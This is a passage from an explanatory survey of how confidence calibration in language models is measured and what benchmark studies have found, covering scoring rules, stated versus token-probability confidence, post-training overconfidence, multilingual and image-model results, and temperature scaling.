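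Suppose a small model gets the question "What is the capital of France?" All the numbers in this example are invented. Without answer options, the model divides its probability as follows.

| Complete output | Probability | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.36 | Paris |
| The capital of France is Paris | 0.22 | Paris |
| It's Paris | 0.18 | Paris |
| Other wordings of Paris | 0.04 | Paris |
| Lyon | 0.09 | Lyon |
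| Marseille | 0.06 | Marseille |
| It's Lyon | 0.05 | Lyon |

When the prompt lists four options and Paris is option B, the model assigns a probability of 0.57 to the letter B and a total of 0.03 to the other three letters. When asked for a probability, the model writes "0.6".

| Kind of confidence | Calculation | Confidence | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option letter | 0.57 / 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
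| Text "Paris" | 0.36 | 0.36 | 1.02 |
| Full sentence, length-corrected (6 tokens) | 0.22^(1/6) | 0.78 | – |
| Sampled answers that mean Paris | 0.36 + 0.22 + 0.18 + 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Stated | – | 0.60 | 0.51 |

A user who accepts only answers with confidence above 75% would accept this one if confidence is measured from the letter or the samples, but reject it if confidence is measured from the text "Paris" or the stated number. The length-corrected scores are not probabilities of competing answers, because the scores for the full sentence (0.78) and the single token "Paris" (0.36) already sum to more than one.

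### Wordings that compete

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) named the problem that different wordings of the same answer take probability from one another. This can change the model's top answer as well as its confidence. When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 ranked "USA" above "Canada", but it ranked "U.S. of A.", a rare wording of the right answer, below "Canada".

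The table compares ways of scoring answer texts by the zero-shot accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model on the sentence-completion test HellaSwag and two sets of science questions. One of these, a relative score, divides an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a generic prompt. This favours answers that the question makes more likely, even if their wording is rare.

| Test | Raw probability | Length-corrected | Relative score |
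|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |
| ARC Easy | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |

Each score is best on one test. Changing the scoring rule changes both the confidence and which answers count as the model's, whereas temperature scaling changes only the confidence. ECEs computed under different scoring rules therefore measure calibration on different sets of answers.

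*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures the competition as the total probability of an option's synonyms, minus the probability of the option as written. For Paris in the example, that is 0.80 − 0.36 = 0.44. The paper notes that competition can't change the prediction if the probability outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two options. Even then, the probability of the listed wording can be much lower than the probability of the answer across all its wordings.

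### Meaning classes

Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues give a formal treatment in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They define a function $B$ that assigns each output $z$ to one of a finite number of classes, given the question $x$. The probability of a class is the total probability of its strings:

$$P_B(k \mid x) = \sum_{z \,:\, B(x,z) = k} P(z \mid x)$$

This turns the language model into an ordinary classifier, whose classes can be meanings. Let $k^*$ be its most probable class and $y$ the reference answer. The model is calibrated with respect to $B$ if

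$$P\big(B(x,y) = k^* \;\big|\; P_B(k^* \mid x) = c\big) = c \quad \text{for every } c$$

For the model to be calibrated, among questions where the top meaning has a probability of 70%, that meaning must be right 70% of the time. This is top-label calibration applied to the new classifier. If $B$ puts every string in its own class, the confidence is the raw probability of the most likely text. If $B$ groups strings only by option letter, the result is a multiple-choice classifier. A model can be calibrated for one choice of $B$ and not for another, so a claim that a language model is calibrated is incomplete unless it specifies $B$.

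Nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible strings, so Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 answers per question at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. A second language model shortened most open-ended answers and merged equivalents such as "Seattle, WA" and "Seattle". If the second model merges two different answers or fails to merge two equivalent ones, the measured confidence changes. The prompts included five worked examples, so these were not zero-shot tests.

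Sampling adds noise to the confidence. If the true share is 80%, the estimate has a standard error of 6 percentage points with 50 samples and 13 with 10. The estimate is also biased upwards when no answer dominates, because the largest group is the largest partly by luck. A model that divides its probability equally among five answers has a true confidence of 20%, but with 10 samples its largest group would contain about 38% of them on average.

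### Which measure each choice permits

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that ECE needs only a confidence and a judgment of whether the answer is correct. One can therefore compute it for all four kinds. NLL over answers needs a probability distribution that includes the correct answer, even when the model chose another.

| Confidence | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| Option letter | Yes | Over the listed options |
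| Full text, raw | Yes | Of the reference wording only |
| Full text, length-corrected | Yes, but the score is not a probability | No |
| Sampled answers | Yes | Over meanings, with a minimum probability |
| Stated, for one answer | Yes | Yes/no score only |

The NLL of a reference text includes a penalty for wording. In the example, the loss is 1.02 if the reference is "Paris", and 0.80 of that comes from the probability the model assigns to other ways of saying Paris.

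Sampled answers cause a different problem, because they may not include the correct one. An answer with a true probability of 5% is missing from 10 samples 60% of the time and from 50 samples 8% of the time. Its estimated probability is then zero, so the evaluator has to set a minimum probability, as with histogram binning.

A single stated confidence $c$ says nothing about how the remaining probability is divided. It supports only a score for the yes/no question of whether the answer is right:

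$$-\big[A \ln c + (1 - A)\ln(1 - c)\big]$$

$A$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This score isn't comparable with an NLL over four options, where guessing uniformly scores 1.39. It also gives a good score to a model that is always wrong and always reports low confidence, which is the problem Chidambaram and Ge identified with the Brier score. One wrong answer with a stated confidence of 100% makes the average score infinite. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using the Brier score for the stated confidence of 15 recent models.

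In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) had models state a probability for every option and rescaled the probabilities when they didn't sum to one. This gives a full distribution over the options, from which one could compute NLL, though the NLL would still be infinite if a model gave the correct option a probability of zero.

### When the provider withholds token probabilities

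Evaluators can read any token probability from a model whose weights they can download. For commercial models, they can read only the probabilities that the provider returns. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) lists what recent models returned, up to March 2026.

| Models | Token probabilities returned |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | Top 20 |
| o1, GPT-5 | None |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | Top 5, in some configurations |
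| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Top 20 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, 3.1 Pro | None |
| All Claude models | None |

A short list of top tokens may leave out some option letters. Michael and colleagues had only the top five tokens for GPT-4o, and they gave missing options a probability of zero. This has little effect on ECE, which uses only the top answer, but it would make NLL infinite whenever the correct option was missing. A missing token can't be more probable than the last one listed, so the evaluator can at least calculate a lower bound on the loss.

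*Certain but not Probable?* (2025) notes that providers also return these lists only for the text the model produced. An evaluator generally can't use them to find the probability of a longer reference answer that the model didn't write. Without token probabilities, the remaining options are to sample repeatedly, which multiplies the computation per question, or to ask the model to state its confidence.

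The probabilities can be uninformative even when they are available. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) could obtain them for only two of its nine models, and 65% to 94% of the scores were above 0.99.

Models that write out their reasoning before answering raise a further difficulty. If the reasoning ends with "therefore the answer is C", the next letter will almost certainly be C, however doubtful the reasoning was. Michael and colleagues found that this distorted their letter probabilities. Testoni and Calixto (2025), in a clinical study titled *Mind the Gap*, left the reasoning out of the score and used only the final answer's tokens, but those probabilities still depend on the reasoning that came before. The probability of answer $k$ given only the question is an average over all the reasoning texts $r$ that the model might have written:

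$$P(k \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, P(k \mid x, r)$$

Repeated sampling estimates this average. If 7 of 10 reasoning texts lead to Paris and the model gives the final answer letter a probability of 99% each time, the letter's probability suggests 99% confidence, while the samples suggest 70%. For current reasoning models, sampling is therefore the better estimate of how likely the model is to reach an answer, although it takes more compute.

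### Sensitivity to small choices

Even the way a tokenizer handles the space before an option letter affects the measured confidence. After "Answer:", it can treat the space as part of the prompt or join it to the letter in a single token. "D" with the space and "D" without it are different tokens, with different probabilities. *Mind the Gap* (2025), a tokenization study unrelated to the clinical one, compared the two on MMLU without worked examples. For the base model Gemma 3 4B, joining the space to the letter lowered ECE from 7.40 points to 1.74 and raised accuracy from 56.3% to 58.0%. Joining them usually helped, but for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct it raised ECE from 3.91 points to 4.87.

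The study then varied the prompt for one base model, Llama 3.1 8B.

| Prompt | Accuracy, separate / joined | ECE (points), separate / joined |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5% / 63.9% | 2.58 / 0.50 |
| Letters in parentheses | 62.1% / 64.2% | 1.92 / 1.07 |
| Numbers instead of letters | 62.2% / 62.2% | 1.94 / 1.94 |
| Options before the question | 44.5% / 48.0% | 6.82 / 2.74 |
| Options reordered (average) | 61.5% / 63.4% | 2.98 / 0.56 |

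The lowest ECEs are about what sampling noise would produce on a test this large, so the difference between 0.50 and 0.56 is not meaningful. Moving the options above the question caused the difference between 0.50 and 2.74, which is too large to be noise. Reordering the options made little difference on average, although particular orders may have had larger effects.

Open-ended answers are even more sensitive. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) asked five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters for a best guess and the probability that it was correct, using four question sets for a total of 20 combinations of model and dataset. They then held each answer fixed and computed its length-corrected token score twice, once after the bare question and once after the original prompt.

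| | Bare question | Original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mean token score | 0.149 | 0.732 |
| ECE of the token score | 0.309 | 0.308 |
| Chance that a right answer outscores a wrong one | 0.568 | 0.757 |

The average ECE is the same because the errors are in opposite directions. The scores were too low in 18 of the 20 combinations after the bare question and too high in all 20 after the original prompt. The prompt also changed how the token scores ranked answers. Stated confidence put a right answer above a wrong one 70.2% of the time, which was more often than the token score did under one prompt and less often than it did under the other.

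Most of the change came from the wording of the instruction. Moving "Answer:" from the user's message to the start of the model's reply had little effect. The grading rule also mattered. When the prompt was the bare question, requiring an exact match with the reference answer changed the ECE difference between stated and token confidence by 0.181. Switching to another ECE estimator changed it by at most 0.027. For this comparison, the prompt and the grading rule deserve more attention than the number of bins.

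### Whether stated confidence is better

The case for asking a model to state its confidence goes back to Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*. They tested five post-trained models, most of which didn't offer token probabilities, so they estimated the models' own probabilities from 10 sampled answers, grouped by meaning, and compared these with stated confidence. They prompted the models for either one guess or four, with a probability for each. The table gives ECE in points on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science exam questions.

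| Model | TriviaQA: sampled / one guess / four guesses | SciQ: sampled / one guess / four guesses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 14.0 / 6.8 / 5.4 | 25.6 / 23.4 / 6.5 |
| GPT-4 | 7.8 / 2.4 / 4.1 | 21.9 / 20.1 / 5.6 |
| Claude 1 | 7.4 / 4.9 / 7.5 | 21.6 / 26.5 / 15.1 |
| Claude 2 | 8.9 / 7.2 / 7.2 | 18.1 / 20.4 / 4.8 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 15.1 / 7.1 / 6.9 | 26.6 / 19.6 / 10.5 |

Stated confidence with one guess had the lower ECE for every model on TriviaQA but for only three of the five on SciQ. Asking for four guesses helped a lot on SciQ. Tian and colleagues took the idea from psychology research, which found that considering alternatives reduces people's overconfidence.

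The advantage was smaller on the Brier score, which is a proper score. After temperature scaling, sampled answers scored better on TriviaQA for four of the five models, and one-guess stated confidence scored better on SciQ for four of the five. The default settings for the Claude models discarded the less likely tokens during sampling. That inflates the share of the most common answer, so the samples probably overstated those models' own confidence.

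Later studies disagree on whether stated confidence or token probabilities are better calibrated. Michael and colleagues found slightly lower ECE for stated confidence in most of their tests of GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models, but the token probabilities came after written reasoning, which had distorted them. In Kim and Kang's experiments, changing the prompt before the token score reversed which of the two had the lower ECE in 8 of the 20 combinations. Some of the disagreement between earlier studies may therefore come from the prompts they used.

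Hsiao found that stated confidence was the more robust signal on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 as the task became more subjective. The models were judging whether texts met a criterion, such as whether a summary was relevant, so the result may not carry over to answering questions. Warning a model in the prompt that it had been overconfident in the past lowered the ECE of stated confidence for all ten models tested. For GPT-4.1, it fell from 11.2 points to 4.0. The same warning could worsen the calibration of an underconfident model, such as OpenAI's o3 on SciQ, which Michael and colleagues found was right 98% of the time with an average stated confidence of 83%.

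Stated confidences are also coarse, and some small models hardly vary them. Michael and colleagues found that when models predicted a person's lifespan, 91% of the confidences from models without a reasoning mode were multiples of 5%, compared with 61% for reasoning models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage, whether or not they were right.

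Asking a model to state its confidence avoids having to add up the probabilities of different wordings, but the stated number still depends on the wording of the answer being rated. Kim and Kang gave their models ready-made answers to rate. On TriviaQA, the models gave the dataset's main form of a correct answer 11 points more confidence than another accepted form. Across all four datasets, they gave a correct answer only 6 points more than a plausible wrong one.

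## What has been measured on question-answering benchmarks

Base models often give well-calibrated answers to benchmark questions. Post-training often worsens their calibration, usually by making them overconfident. Most studies since 2022 have found this pattern, but the calibration error varies a lot with the questions, the language and the way the model answers.

### The early evidence

Calibration became a routine measurement for language models in 2022, when Stanford University's HELM benchmark reported ECE alongside accuracy for about 30 models. In the same year, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic's base models, which had 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. When the prompt listed the options with letters, the largest models were well calibrated on MMLU and many other multiple-choice tests. They were well calibrated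 even with no worked examples in the prompt, and five examples improved calibration further. Larger models were nearly always better calibrated. Across tasks, though, accuracy and calibration were not noticeably correlated.

Calibration depended on the question format. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option of each MMLU question with "none of the above", accuracy fell sharply and calibration got worse, because the models chose that option too rarely. Including worked examples in the prompt didn't fix this. A model can compare the listed answers well and still be poor at judging that none of them is right, as CLIP can be when an image shows an object that isn't among its labels.

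They also had models answer open questions and then give the probability that each answer was true. Without worked examples, this probability was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding examples improved calibration more than it improved the models' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

In a quick experiment in the same paper, Kadavath and colleagues tested a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer. The model was badly overconfident, but a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this on three tests. With two options, that temperature lowers a confidence of 99% to 86%. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause distortions that adjusting the temperature can't fix.

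OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) contains the best-known comparison of a model's calibration before and after post-training. On a subset of MMLU, the base model had an ECE of 0.007 and the post-trained model had an ECE of 0.074.

### Open-ended answers

Multiple-choice questions are a favourable case because the whole answer is a single letter. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* tested whether base models are also calibrated when they answer in their own words. It defined confidence as the share of 50 sampled answers that had the same meaning, and measured calibration error with SmoothECE.

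The study covered more than 650 combinations of model, question set and answering style. The models came from several families and had 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Of the four question sets, GSM8K has school math word problems and OpenMathInstruct-2 has mostly competition math problems. The other two are SimpleQA, a set of factual questions chosen to be hard for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and TriviaQA. Each model answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or after written reasoning.

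Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered briefly or in a sentence, including those with under a billion parameters. In these two styles, calibration error did not correlate with accuracy. Post-trained models were often miscalibrated in every style, and usually overconfident.

Written reasoning also made base models miscalibrated on the mathematical sets, but underconfident rather than overconfident. Suppose a model samples 50 solutions to each problem, and each time 70% of them reach the right answer while the rest are spread across different wrong answers. The most common answer is then always right, so accuracy is 100%, but confidence is only 70%. Nakkiran and colleagues found roughly this pattern on GSM8K. Taking the most common answer works well there despite the large calibration error. Post-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on GSM8K, but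 overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct-2.

### Why predicting text might produce calibrated answers

Pretraining does not explicitly involve the meaning of an answer, so calibration over meanings needs an explanation. Nakkiran and colleagues, building on work by Błasiok and others, propose that if a simple change to the model's confidence would lower its training loss, training should already have made that change.

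Take all the questions on which the model gives its top answer a confidence $c$, and let $a$ be how often that answer is right. Multiply the probability of every string that expresses the top answer by $e^t$, then rescale so that the probabilities again sum to one. The average NLL changes by

$$\Delta(t) = \ln\!\big(1 - c + c\,e^{t}\big) - a\,t$$

The slope at $t = 0$ is $c - a$. If the model is overconfident, the slope is positive and a slightly negative $t$ lowers the loss, while if it is underconfident, a slightly positive $t$ lowers it. Because the function is convex, $t = 0$ is the best choice exactly when $c = a$. Therefore, a model is calibrated at every level of confidence if and only if no adjustment of this kind can lower its loss.

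In the invented example about the capital of France, the model gave a probability of 80% to answers that meant Paris. If answers at that confidence are right only 70% of the time, the best adjustment multiplies their probability by 0.58 and then rescales, which lowers the loss by 0.028 nats per question.

A language model can't make this adjustment in one go, because it writes token by token. It has to change the probability of each next token according to where that token is likely to lead. If $g$ is the probability that the answer will end up meaning Paris once the token is in place, the right factor is

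$$1 - g + g\,e^{t}$$

The token "Paris" gets a factor of 0.58 and "Lyon" a factor of 1. "It's" can lead to either city, and in the example it leads to Paris 78% of the time, so its factor is 0.67. The adjustment therefore requires $g$ from the first token on, which means the model has to predict what it will answer, though not whether the answer is right.

A model can easily tell in advance how it will answer a question about a capital city, but it usually can't tell what the result of a long calculation will be until it has worked through the steps. This would explain why base models lost their calibration when they reasoned in writing.

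Only part of this argument has a proof. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* proves exact and approximate versions of the equivalence between calibration and the absence of a loss-lowering adjustment. It also proves that a small circuit can carry out the adjustment if the model's values of $g$ are available. A slightly larger model could therefore represent the adjustment, but this doesn't show that training would find it. The claim that pretraining removes every easily learned improvement is an assumption. An earlier theorem by Błasiok and others supports a weaker version, about networks that minimise their loss over a family slightly larger than the one needed to express the adjustment.

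The assumption must also hold for the test questions, not just for web text as a whole. Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect it to hold for TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, on which much of a model's training text is wrong. People often use a model zero-shot because the task is unfamiliar, so this condition limits how much reassurance the theory offers.

To test the mechanism, researchers added a small set of trainable weights to Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes and trained these weights to predict, from a GSM8K question alone, how the model's own answers would be distributed. Where the predictions were poor, the model's calibration error tended to be high, as the theory implies. The evidence is a correlation on one question set. If it holds more widely, the test could be useful to people without labeled data, because it doesn't require correct answers.

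The mechanism may also explain why image classifiers have a more mixed record. Language model developers watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises, whereas classifier developers have often watched the error rate and kept training while the loss got worse, as Guo and colleagues saw with their 110-layer network.

### What post-training changes

The argument holds only if the model is trained with NLL or another proper score. Supervised fine-tuning meets this condition because it still trains the model to predict text, using examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning does not meet it, and neither does direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the preferred answer in each of many pairs.

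Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The base model and a version with only supervised fine-tuning were fairly well calibrated, while a version with both supervised fine-tuning and DPO was much worse. This comparison is stronger than most because all three versions share the same pretraining, but it covers only one model, and the DPO version also had more training.

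In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (June 2026), Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense compared six base models with their post-trained versions on MMLU, using zero-shot prompts, which contain no worked examples. They ran each post-trained model both with the base model's plain prompt and with its own chat template, the markup that separates the user's messages from the model's.

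| Model | Accuracy, base / chat | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained, plain | ECE, post-trained, chat | Brier, base / chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% / 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 0.171 / 0.201 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% / 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 0.123 / 0.143 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% / 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 0.171 / 0.246 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% / 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 0.114 / 0.143 |
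| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% / 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 0.197 / 0.416 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% / 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 0.142 / 0.245 |

Post-training raised average ECE by 13 points with the prompt held fixed, and the chat template added nearly 3 more. Every post-trained model was more accurate than its base model but had a worse Brier score. The gain in accuracy did not make up for the probabilities becoming less informative, or at least less trustworthy.

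The study seems to have used only about 285 questions, since nearly all its accuracies are exact multiples of 1/285. That would fit a sample of five questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. On 285 questions, with ten equally filled bins and about 70% accuracy, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.07 from sampling noise alone, so most of the base models are hard to distinguish from perfectly calibrated ones. The rise for Llama 3.1 70B could also be partly noise, but the rises for both Gemma models are far too large to be explained that way.

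Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then tested whether a model gives an answer higher confidence when it appears to be the model's own. They placed the same answer in either the model's turn or the user's and asked the model how likely it was to be correct. Confidence was 16 to 27 points higher on average when the answer was in the model's turn, depending on how they asked. Moving the answer to the user's turn lowered ECE by 10 to 26 points and needed no labels. The gain may be smaller in ordinary use, because they showed the models all four options of each question, one at a time. Three-quarters of the answers were therefore wrong, and almost anything that lowers confidence would improve ECE on such a set.

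### Stated confidence and the difficulty of the questions

Many providers withhold token probabilities, so recent tests of commercial models mostly use stated confidence. In May 2026, Michael and colleagues published results for 11 models on six question sets. Averaged across all models and question sets, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

That average combines large errors in opposite directions. The table shows two of the sets, one of logic puzzles from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT) and one of reading questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam.

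| Model | Logic: right / stated | Logic: ECE | Reading: right / stated | Reading: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% / 89% | 0.57 | 84% / 86% | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o | 36% / 86% | 0.50 | 93% / 79% | 0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45% / 71% | 0.33 | 99% / 83% | 0.17 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% / 100% | 0.05 | 94% / 87% | 0.10 |
| o3 | 97% / 82% | 0.15 | 98% / 76% | 0.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% / 98% | 0.01 | 99% / 93% | 0.07 |

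GPT-4o was overconfident by 50 points on the logic puzzles and underconfident by 14 on the reading questions. Psychologists call this pattern in people the hard-easy effect. It arises whenever confidence changes less than accuracy as questions get harder. The logic figures come from only 86 of the 230 puzzles, because Michael and colleagues kept those for which every model returned a usable answer.

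LifeEval is a question set designed to vary difficulty without changing the kind of question. The model is given a person's sex and minimum age, and it outputs a predicted age at death and the probability that this prediction is within a given number of years. American life tables provide the true probability, so the comparison doesn't depend on single right or wrong outcomes. On average, the models gave a probability of 34% for being within one year, when the true figure was 10%, and 81% for being within 20 years, when the true figure was 92%.

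Reasoning models did much better than other models on LifeEval. Their average ECE was 0.037, compared with 0.150, and the correlation between their stated confidence and the true probability was 0.94, compared with 0.48. Some had evidently memorised the life tables, as an automated check found strong signs of this in about 70% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Claude Sonnet 3.7 had an ECE of 0.040 with almost no signs of memorisation, so memorisation can't fully explain the reasoning models' results.

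These results are compatible with the finding that written reasoning breaks calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* measured how often sampled answers agreed, while the models in these results stated their confidence as a number after reasoning. A model can be wrong, before it starts reasoning, about its chance of reaching an answer and still judge the finished answer well.

ConfidenceBench, by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, appeared in July 2026. Its 200 four-option questions are unpublished, which keeps them out of training data. Fifty questions test spatial reasoning, 50 test exact arithmetic and 50 test the wording of well-known books. Nobody could answer the other 50 without having been present, such as what colour a particular kiosk in Madrid was on a certain day. Each of 15 models answered every question three times. A volunteer also took the test, with internet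 access and one minute per question.

The benchmark's main measure is the Brier score of a model's stated confidence that its chosen answer is right. The baseline is 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence. A more informative baseline is the score the model would get by always stating its overall accuracy, since comparing against it shows whether varying the confidence from question to question helped.

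| Answerer | Accuracy | Brier | Brier if it always stated its accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.067 |
| GPT-5, low effort | 74.9% | 0.141 | 0.188 | 0.078 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 | 0.169 |
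| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same Brier score because Gemini was right more often, while Claude's confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. The volunteer's confidence separated right and wrong answers best. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have had a much better Brier score if it had stated 55% confidence for every answer.

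The ECEs near the top of the table provide little information about calibration, because even a perfectly calibrated model would score about 0.08 on 200 questions, assuming ten equally filled bins and 75% accuracy in each. It would score somewhat less if many of its answers had confidence near 100%. The effect of reasoning effort is also uncertain. GPT-5's Brier score was 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort, and each figure varied by about 0.01 between runs.

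### Averages that hide differences

A model's calibration in English can be a poor guide to its calibration in other languages. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested eight model families on professionally translated versions of MMLU in 14 languages besides English, with eight worked examples in the language of the question. Llama 3's ECE was 4.6 points in English and averaged 23.1 in the other languages, where the model was mostly underconfident.

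| Language | Accuracy | ECE (points) | Chance that a right answer outscores a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61.2% | 4.6 | 80% |
| Portuguese | 50.4% | 10.5 | 71% |
| German | 44.4% | 25.8 | 65% |
| Arabic | 38.2% | 33.1 | 61% |
| Yoruba | 27.4% | 8.2 | 58% |

Yoruba had the second-lowest ECE, but the model did barely better than guessing in that language, and its confidence did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Someone who used ECE alone to choose which languages to support would rank Yoruba well above German.

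Olmo 3 was the only family with a higher ECE in English than in other languages, at 28.7 points against 27.2. Among the other families, Qwen3, which was trained on text in 119 languages, had the smallest gap, with 12.1 points in English and 13.7 in other languages. Zhou and colleagues also read probabilities from earlier layers of each network. For most languages other than English, a layer in roughly the last quarter of the network was better calibrated than the final one. They suspect that training dominated by English reshapes the final layers at the expense of other languages.

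Some individual figures may be unreliable. In Chinese, Llama 3 was right 23.1% of the time, which is below chance, so the prompt or the scoring may have failed. The reported ECE is 41.9 points and the Brier score is 0.196. An average gap of 0.42 adds at least 0.176 to a Brier score, which leaves at most 0.02 for refinement. That term should be much larger, because the model's confidence hardly separated right answers from wrong ones. The two figures are therefore unlikely to both be correct for the same set of confidences. Leaving Chinese out lowers the average for other languages by only about a point.

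Two versions of one model can also have almost the same accuracy but very different calibration. Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, gave post-trained models the full records of 183 patients who had been screened or treated for breast cancer. The models answered 1,664 multiple-choice questions, such as whether a tumour was invasive.

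| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | Largest gap in any bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 95.7% | 83.4% | 0.123 | 0.561 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95.0% | 98.8% | 0.039 | 0.643 |

Llama 3.3's ECE is about a third of Llama 3.1's, but for both models the error rate implied by their confidence is off by a factor of about four. A doctor relying on Llama 3.3's confidence would expect about 1% of its answers to be wrong, when 5% are. With Llama 3.1, the doctor would expect 17% to be wrong, when 4% are. Overestimating Llama 3.1's error rate wastes time on needless checking, whereas underestimating Llama 3.3's could let an error through. The calibration error in the worst bin was also slightly higher for Llama 3.3, though that figure may come from very few answers.

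Medical training had no consistent effect on calibration in the same study. Gemma 3 27B had an ECE of 0.045, while MedGemma 27B, a version adapted to medicine, had an ECE of 0.193 with nearly the same accuracy. Of the two 4-billion-parameter models, MedGemma was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.156 against 0.238 for Gemma 3.

### Models that take images and answer in words

LLaVA and similar models combine an image encoder with a language model. Unlike CLIP, they write answers to questions about an image, so their confidence comes from token probabilities. Their calibration can get worse when the image is missing.

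Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap*, tested a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model from 2023 on 4,500 questions about photographs. They then replaced each photograph with a detailed description that LLaVA had written, and finally with an image generated from that description.

| Input with the question | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 88.3% | 0.088 |
| Description | 72.3% | 0.254 |
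| Image generated from the description | 84.4% | 0.149 |

The generated image can't contain more information about the original photograph than the description does. Since the image restored most of the accuracy and over half of the calibration, lost detail can't be the main cause of the drop. LLaVA seems to handle the same content better when it is given as an image.

On questions without pictures, LLaVA was less accurate and had a higher ECE than Vicuna, the language model it was built from. On MMLU and a set of school science questions, LLaVA was right 39.8% of the time with an ECE of 0.420, while Vicuna was right 53.9% of the time with an ECE of 0.201. When Kim and colleagues derived confidence from the agreement between sampled answers, the gap in ECE shrank to about 0.05, but Vicuna's was still lower. They also report a higher ECE for a Qwen2.5 model that takes images (0.078) than for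 a text-only one (0.034). That comparison is less useful because the text-only model was a base model and the other was post-trained.

Temperature scaling with 500 labelled questions lowered LLaVA's ECE on the text-only tests from 0.420 to 0.095. Kim and colleagues' method, which trains a small module to supply stand-ins for the missing image features, lowered ECE to 0.037 and raised accuracy to 62.2%. On eight tests that the module had not trained on, it lowered average ECE from 0.384 to 0.125.

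The module, described as supplying imagined visual information, may mostly have learned how to answer multiple-choice questions, since it was trained on 2,000 labelled ones. On science questions that come with pictures, LLaVA had an ECE of 0.305 when it saw the real pictures and 0.094 when the module's output replaced all of them. It is hard to see how imagined images would make LLaVA better calibrated than the real ones did.

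### Recalibrating post-trained models

A single temperature corrected the calibration of Anthropic's early model on three tests, and a temperature fitted on ImageNet works for most CLIP-type models on other images. In August 2026, Jin, Wang and colleagues reported in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* that temperatures transferred less reliably for four post-trained language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They tested each model on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and three other datasets, with one temperature fitted on questions of the same kind and another on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and answers. The table gives ECE in points.

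| Model | No correction | Temperature, same kind of question | Temperature, Alpaca | CALM, Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 17.8 | 2.2 | 25.1 | 10.5 |
| Vicuna 7B | 5.8 | 2.9 | 9.5 | 3.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 11.2 | 5.9 | 6.1 | 8.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 33.5 | 5.6 | 27.4 | 8.2 |

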